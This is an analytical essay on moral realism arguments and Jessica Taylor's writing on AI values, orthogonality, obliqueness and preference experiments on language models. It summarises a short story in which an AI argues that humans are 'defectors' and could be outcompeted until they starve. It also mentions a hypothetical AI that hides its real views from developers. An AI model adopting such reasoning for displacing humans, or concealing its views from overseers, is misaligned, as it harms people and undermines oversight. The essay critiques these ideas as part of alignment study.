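3. So there are moral facts.

Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the strategy, Cowie and Rowland explain that it works by showing that an argument against morality would also undermine something the argument's supporters want to keep.

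Cuneo supports the first premise by comparing moral facts with facts about what you are justified in believing. One objection to moral facts is that they would be very odd, since they would give you reasons regardless of what you want. Facts about justified belief look just as odd. Another objection is that there is too much moral disagreement for moral facts to exist. According to the review of *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cuneo responds by stressing how intertwined the two domains are, since people who disagree about morals also disagree deeply about which religious beliefs are credible.

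Cuneo defends the second premise by describing what would follow from denying it. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, he says that denying that any belief could be irrational or justified has very serious consequences. His book lists three "undesirable results" of saying that there are no epistemic facts. First, there would be no reason to believe anything, including that there are no epistemic facts. Second, no belief would be better justified than any other. Third, there would be no arguments for anything, because an argument offers its premises as reasons to accept its conclusion. According to vidak's *A Proof for Moral Realism*, Cuneo adds that nobody could then be even minimally rational, since that requires at least taking oneself to have reasons for one's beliefs.

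Cowie (2015), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, tries to show that no argument of this type can work. Suppose the departure board shows your train leaving at 8:25. This is evidence in Cowie's sense because it raises the probability of an 8:25 departure, given what else you know. He asks whether your reason to believe that the train leaves at 8:25 is anything more than this relation between evidence and hypothesis.

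If it is something more, an error theorist can reject it. She agrees that the board makes an 8:25 departure likely, but denies that this gives you a reason to believe in it regardless of what you want. This is a small step for her, since she already denies that torturing the innocent is wrong. Cuneo's three results don't rule out her position, because a theory can be true and supported by evidence even if nobody has a categorical reason to believe it.

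If your reason is nothing more than the relation, the second premise is safe but the first fails. Epistemic reasons then reduce to facts about probability, which science uses all the time. Nobody has found an equally plausible reduction for moral reasons that apply regardless of what you want, so an error theorist can keep epistemic facts and reject moral ones.

Cowie leans towards thinking that evidence alone doesn't give you a reason to believe something. He compares epistemic reasons to legal ones. In a country with unjust laws, you may have a legal reason to do something dreadful but no real reason to do it. Similarly, you may have evidence about a trivial matter without any reason to form a belief about it.

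Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, replies on Cuneo's behalf. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", though both halves could be true. Campbell finds the same absurdity in "I have evidence that *p* but no reason to believe it". For example, someone might find a tiger's paw print in the forest and agree that it makes a tiger nearby more likely, but say he has no reason to believe there is one because he doesn't care about the evidence. If Campbell is right that this makes no sense, anyone who accepts that there is evidence has accepted reasons that don't depend on his interests. Campbell also denies that these reasons reduce to plain facts about probability, so he thinks both of Cuneo's premises stand.

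Campbell's observation is sound, but it may not support his conclusion. You can have evidence about how many letters are on a page without having any reason to consider the question. Once you do ask, though, you can't ignore the evidence and believe what you like. Castro (2018), in *The Sources of Epistemic Normativity*, argues that this is because forming a belief is already an attempt to get at the truth, which is why you couldn't bring yourself to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for any amount of money. On this account, the man in the forest is absurd because he is trying to find out whether there is a tiger while ignoring what he finds. His aim and the evidence are enough to explain the absurdity, without a norm that binds him independently of that aim.

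Another of Cuneo's critics starts from nearly the same observation as Campbell but reaches the opposite conclusion. "This would make people happy, but is it good?" is a real question, while "The evidence strongly supports this, but is it reasonable to believe?" hardly is. So epistemic facts may just be descriptive facts about evidence, even if moral facts are something more. Taylor might object that judging evidence already relies on norms, and some philosophers explain probability in terms of what it is reasonable to believe. Cowie thinks it would be unwelcome if Cuneo's argument depended on such a theory of probability.

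Taylor's argument is only partly similar to Cuneo's. Cuneo argues for facts that hold independently of what anyone thinks, whereas Taylor argues that reasonable agents accept certain oughts, which they could do even if Cuneo's facts didn't exist. A commenter tried to build a moral version of Taylor's argument, reasoning that there are things you should do if you want to be good, so every mind that wants to be good should do them. This is true but useless until someone says what being good is. Accurate belief needs much less explaining, which is one reason Taylor's argument works better for inquiry than for morals.

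### The web, and what came before it

Taylor describes is-claims and ought-claims as "a giant web of interdependence". For example, you trust a mathematics journal because mathematicians ought to check proofs, and you think they ought to because unchecked proofs often contain mistakes, which is an is-claim.

It is unclear how the web could have started, because if every ought needed an established fact and every established fact needed an ought, neither could come first. Taylor says that some oughts must come before any "is", or arrive together with it, and therefore can't depend on facts already established. She doubts that these oughts could be objective, because objectivity would also come after them. Her candidate for such an ought is "organize!". For the world to produce a map of itself without already containing one, it had to organize itself into something that represents the world.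 She means the directed motion itself, because the written word "organize!" can't do anything unless something can read it.

It is hard to see which agent this ought applies to. Before there were minds, nobody could accept it or fail to, and Taylor reads "should" as applying to an agent that is trying to do something. She may only mean that matter did organize itself, which is a factual claim even though she words it as an ought.

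She also points out that people can give up on knowledge by lying and confusing themselves, and that a process which kept doing this without correcting itself would end in "rubble, not reason". Anyone able to think about the matter must therefore belong to a process that has mostly avoided this. This explains well why reasoners have such norms, but it doesn't show that the norms are correct. Similarly, everyone alive descends from people who had children, but it doesn't follow that everyone ought to have them.

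Taylor allows that other kinds of minds and societies could have other webs, though we can think about those webs only from within our own. Clarke-Doane's argument makes this more troubling. He says that any ought, including an epistemic one, has a rival "ought-twin" that recommends something else. Knowing what you ought to do leaves open whether to follow the ought or its twin. Adding that you ought to follow the ought doesn't settle the question, because you ought-twin to follow the twin. Taylor could reply that nobody chooses between webs from outside all of them. That explains why we keep using ours, but someone in another web could give the same explanation.

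A commenter suggested that Taylor's argument could lead to a constructivist theory of ethics, but wasn't sure that Taylor meant one. Its premises are that moral norms are one kind of norm among others, and that norms are always ways of performing a function or achieving an end. The commenter hoped that such a theory would avoid nihilism, relativism and realism. It isn't nihilist, because some norms do serve their ends. It isn't simply relativist, because a rule, such as one for building bridges, can fail to serve its end however many people believe in it. It isn't realist, because it doesn't require norms that exist apart from all ends.

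This is the most natural reading of the 2019 essay. It fits Taylor's reliance on functions and explains why the norms of mathematics apply to people who do mathematics. The gap is in the second premise, which doesn't explain where ends come from. A price-fixing cartel has ends too, and rules that serve them, such as not undercutting other members. A constructivist who calls some norms moral but not the cartel's has to say which ends count, and inquiry alone can't settle that. At most, inquiry supplies the rules people need to learn from each other, such as honesty among colleagues and a fair hearing for witnesses. The duty not to be cruel to infants, who can't give testimony or proofs, would have to come from some other end.

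## What Taylor's later writing implies for giving an AI values

### A machine that treats people as defectors

In November 2023 Taylor published a short story, "Moral Reality Check", in which an AI uses an argument very like her 2019 one against humanity. The fictional company ExxenAI considers its language model safe because training rewards only short-term prediction, which should give the model no long-term plans. Derek, who works on alignment there, worries that the model may predict what people write by treating it as a distorted version of some ideal reason and morality. You could predict a child's sums in the same way, by working out the right answers and then allowing for her usual mistakes. Derek finds concepts inside the model that seem to represent this ideal and builds a version that gives them much more weight. His sceptical colleague Janet then questions this new version.

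The amplified model looks for moral rules that very different agents could share. It rejects the view that morality is about good consequences, because intelligent agents don't agree on which consequences are good, so on that view "moral" only means "wants what I want". One such shared rule is to tell the truth, for much the same reasons as in Taylor's 2019 essay. Another is Kant's rule against making an exception of yourself. If Alice takes Bob's money because she would rather have it, Bob could say the same, and she can't want everyone to steal without undermining the property she hopes to gain.

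According to the model, a super-moral AI would keep such rules more consistently than people do. It would cooperate with its copies and trade with AIs with other aims. People break their own laws and often have no coherent goals, so the AI would count them as defectors and limit their influence. It wouldn't need to kill anyone to do this. AIs could outcompete people for work and buy up the land, and people might then starve. The model compares this to Alice not giving her spare food to Bob, which a libertarian wouldn't call murder.

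Derek and Janet train a second version of the AI to criticise the first. It objects that horrible intentions can pass a test of consistency, and that two AIs with different consistent codes might each see the other as a defector and go to war. It says people may be unable to keep the rules, and if they can't, it doubts that they are obliged to. It also argues that driving a population off its land by economic means can be genocide too, and that a rich economy could afford a basic income for everyone. It adds that nobody has shown that the concepts Derek amplified really are reason and morality. Finally, it argues that even if the AI were more moral than people, it wouldn't follow that people should let it replace them, because morality involves negotiating from the values you actually have.

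Janet notices that these criticisms don't form a rival theory. They don't need to, because the case for letting people die out is missing a crucial step. A rule against making exceptions for yourself doesn't settle who owns the land or whether you may let someone starve, and the model's answers to both questions come from libertarianism. One reader similarly pointed out that a libertarian AI could satisfy Kant's test and still do nothing while humanity died out.

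Another reader worried that an argument for human extinction might be so right that most people would accept it. Someone replied that such an argument would be persuasive, but not necessarily right. A further objection was that "ethical" is a bad target for AI developers even if a universal ethics exists. Such an ethics might, for instance, require giving power to beings in proportion to their sentience, and humans could lose out badly.

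Taylor added in the discussion that moral realism could be important even if it is technically false. If reasoners with limited computing power tend to come to believe in it, people will have to deal with machines that act on that belief. Realism is therefore partly a forecasting question, and a year later she approached the relation between intelligence and values in the same way.

### Between orthogonality and convergence

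Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) argues mainly against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She takes two versions of the thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The weak version holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong version adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal itself. Taylor thinks this implies that the agent's program would be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal.

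Taylor calls the opposite extreme diagonality, the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence rises. She rejects both this and strong orthogonality. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. She presents her arguments as intuitive and says that nobody on either side has rigorous ones.

One argument starts from limits on computing power. Theorists usually describe an agent's values by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real agent can calculate this in a complicated world, so weak agents can't begin with coherent utilities, but stronger agents have a reason to acquire them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the drink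 she started with and three pence less. A smart agent would notice this and stop, so values tend to become more coherent as intelligence rises. Strong orthogonality is therefore false.

This is convincing, but coherence is a weak requirement. An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples can both be coherent. The argument shows that intelligence affects the form of an agent's values, but not whether it affects what the agent wants. Taylor's reply to another reader is more helpful on that question. She said that an animal without a sufficiently complex brain is unlikely to be social and so won't have a social animal's values, and that animals that can't do mathematics won't value its beauty.

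### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor also argues that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose you think rain and dry weather are equally likely, and you are deciding whether to take an umbrella. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain. The utilities below are invented.

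| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: probability** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **Second agent: probability** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Take the umbrella | 3 | 4 | 10/3 |
| Leave it | 0 | 8 | 8/3 |

Both agents take the umbrella. In fact they will make the same choice whatever the options are. If an action is worth *u* to you in the rain and *v* in dry weather, the second agent's expected utility is

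(2/3)(*u*/2) + (1/3)*v* = (*u* + *v*)/3,

which is always two-thirds of your (*u* + *v*)/2. Multiplying every option by the same positive number doesn't change which is best.

Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either. She rightly considers this argument weaker than the one from coherence. The example shows that an observer can't tell the two agents apart by their choices, but not that either agent's values would change if it got smarter. Someone could answer that part of our beliefs changes as we learn, while the rest stays fixed along with our values. Taylor doubts that beliefs divide up like this, based on a theory of mathematical guesswork.

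### Logical induction

Logical induction is a procedure for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of simple programs trade on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets as proofs come in, and the prices serve as probabilities. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. Taylor treats it as the best available model of how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

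Some statements are undecidable: the axioms neither prove nor refute them, so the theorem prover never settles bets on them. Two logical inductors can therefore disagree about such a statement forever, which Taylor takes as evidence against full convergence. But their probabilities for it don't stay fixed either. If an inductor starts by giving both an undecidable statement and its negation a probability of 0.6, traders can profit from the mistake, and the two probabilities will move until they add up to about 1. It is also hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. Taylor concludes that the system doesn't divide neatly into a part that converges under reflection and a part that reflection leaves unchanged.

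To connect this with values, she imagines adding symbols for utility to the theory that the inductor reasons about. Its judgments about how good outcomes are would then become more consistent over time, like its other judgments. That is plausible for an agent that has to work out what it values. It is less clear why a designer couldn't store the utility function separately, where the market can't change it. Taylor answers that the beliefs would still fail to converge fully, so the designer would have to worry about whether they matched human judgment. This is a real problem for alignment, but someone could acknowledge it and still accept strong orthogonality about goals.

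### Goals that outlive their ontology

Taylor's argument about ontology most directly concerns what agents want. An agent's ontology is the list of kinds of things it takes to exist. Its goals refer to things on this list, and learning more can change the list. Suppose you want two fireworks on distant planets to go off at the same moment. According to relativity, whether they do depends on how the observer is moving. Your goal doesn't specify an observer, so you have to revise it or drop it. Taylor's own examples include people who study physics and start to feel that free will and morality are fake, which leaves them unsure how to apply the values they had.

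One could try to preserve the old goal by translating the new picture of the world back into the old one. This works well when the new picture only adds detail, but Taylor worries that it often changes the structure too. If a house turns out to have more rooms than you thought, connected differently, you can only line up the two plans by distorting one of them. One could choose the translation with the least distortion, but Taylor thinks that how to measure distortion is itself a matter of preference. She knows of no satisfactory solution and says she would change her mind if someone found one.

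So more intelligent agents will tend to have different goals, since they describe the world differently. If this is right, paperclips are a more natural goal for a mind of about human ability than for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

None of this seriously undermines weak orthogonality. A reader argued that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent utility function, as long as the function refers to things that exist. Taylor says only that her arguments put the weak version in doubt. When someone asked why she rejects full convergence, her rough answer was that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible, which is close to the weak version.

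### Three degrees from convergence

Taylor thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with existing human values, because those values would have to change on the way. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current. You can steer, but if the current is strong you will mostly go where it goes. She advises people to think about modest increases in intelligence, such as their own use of neural networks, and about how to limit how much their values change in the process.

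How much influence designers keep over an AI's values depends on how strongly intelligence shapes those values. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", meaning almost fully convergent, but adds that it is unclear what question she is answering. A reader who defended weak orthogonality guessed 60 degrees. Nobody has said how to measure the angle, and none of Taylor's arguments supports a number as small as 3.

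She also says that her thesis doesn't imply that moral realists are right or that superintelligent machines will be good. But when Wei Dai, a longtime writer on LessWrong, asked her in the discussion about his *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, she called the first alternative "roughly my view". On this view, most intelligent beings in the multiverse share similar preferences because there are facts about what preferences one should have, and species advanced enough to settle many galaxies tend to discover these facts. Wei Dai labels this alternative realist and says it doesn't include the possibility that beings come to agree by striking a bargain.

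These two statements are compatible, since Taylor may believe in realism for reasons other than obliqueness, but there is some tension between them. A guess of 3 degrees does suggest that advanced minds have similar preferences. But Wei Dai's option also includes an explanation for the similarity, and nothing in the case for obliqueness supports that explanation. Minds might become similar because incoherent ones lose money, or, as a reader of Wei Dai's post suggested, because they evolved under similar pressures. Taylor's "roughly" is probably best read as agreement about the convergence more than about its cause, though Taylor's 2025 interest in moral naturalism makes it possible that Taylor accepts Wei Dai's explanation too.

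Wei Dai places Yudkowsky's view at the third or fourth option on his list. On the third, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how each agent should turn its muddled drives and intuitions into proper preferences. On the fourth, there are no facts of either kind, and people simply reflect until their views settle. Taylor regards the third as the main view on which it makes sense to try to build an AI that carries out human values. Translating those values into a new ontology is a technical problem if a correct translation exists. Otherwise, someone has to choose a translation, and the resulting values are partly new.

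### Whether to keep the options open

Wei Dai is unsure which of his six options is true, and thinks that uncertainty is a reason for caution. He would like some trustworthy group, not including himself, to "grab hold of the whole future" in case that turns out to matter. Pausing AI development might also preserve the options. He asked Taylor how she could justify telling people not to worry about this, since she would have to confidently rule out several philosophical positions. A general method for carrying values from one ontology to another may exist, and the failure to find one so far is weak evidence that nobody can.

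Taylor answered that people who tried to take control of the future have a mixed record and a mostly bad reputation, so trying to do so isn't a safe default. Communists could likewise have argued that world revolution was the cautious choice, given what capitalism might destroy. She compared the reasoning to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets you to act by describing a huge payoff you can't quite rule out. Another reader thought people who had tried to keep humanity in general in charge, without favouring themselves, had done rather well. Taylor replied that industrialists, for example, had only tried to shape part of the future.

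She also said that her thesis is falsifiable, and that she would focus on the case in which it is true. That is a sensible way for a researcher to choose what to study, but it doesn't answer Wei Dai, who was asking what people should do while they don't know whether the thesis is true. Her historical argument is better, but it counts mainly against seizing control and much less against a pause.

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) describes what could go wrong when developers are too certain. If training makes an AI certain that it should align with humans, it might suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on this, and so become a worse philosopher. Or it might see that such certainty is unjustified and hide what it thinks. On Taylor's view, this conflict is hard to avoid, because if good reasoning changes values, developers who keep an AI's values fixed may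 also limit its reasoning.

### Evidence from language models

Some people think convergence is already visible. One speaker in *Dialogue*, a conversation with the AI researcher Davidad, says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. This is a stronger claim than Taylor makes. Experiments on models' preferences can test parts of the idea.

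Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They looked for cycles like the one with tea, coffee and juice. A model answering at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The rate fell as models' scores on a broad test of knowledge rose, and it was below 1% in the largest models. The more capable models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on overlapping data.

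These were stated preferences, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences affect performance by keeping a writing task the same and changing only whether success would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. They found no reliable effect on the quality of the work. So a model may rank outcomes consistently without having goals that match the ranking.

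Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on whatever task they chose. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of occupational tasks. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the occupational tasks. With 13 models, −0.25 is indistinguishable from zero. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that as models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they stayed as incoherent or became more so.

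Agreement between models also depended on the task. Wang and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of question types, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for occupational sectors, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. When the models could write about anything, 84% of the essays were "contemplative". Given tools and free time, the models did quite different things. Some drew fractals, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

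The coherence results give some support to Taylor's argument about limited agents, at least for simple choices. The similarity results are much harder to interpret. Strong models tended to agree with each other, and so did weak ones, as we would expect from obliqueness, but newer models also share newer training methods. All of the models learned from human writing, so they might agree about relationship advice even if intelligent minds in general don't tend to agree. A better test would train models of several sizes on very different data and check whether the larger ones had more similar preferences.

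One experiment in *Utility Engineering* supports orthogonality. The researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. The retraining presumably had little effect on the model's intelligence, so developers can currently change at least some of a model's values while its intelligence stays about the same. Taylor's claim is mostly about far more capable minds, whose intelligence may have a stronger influence on their values.
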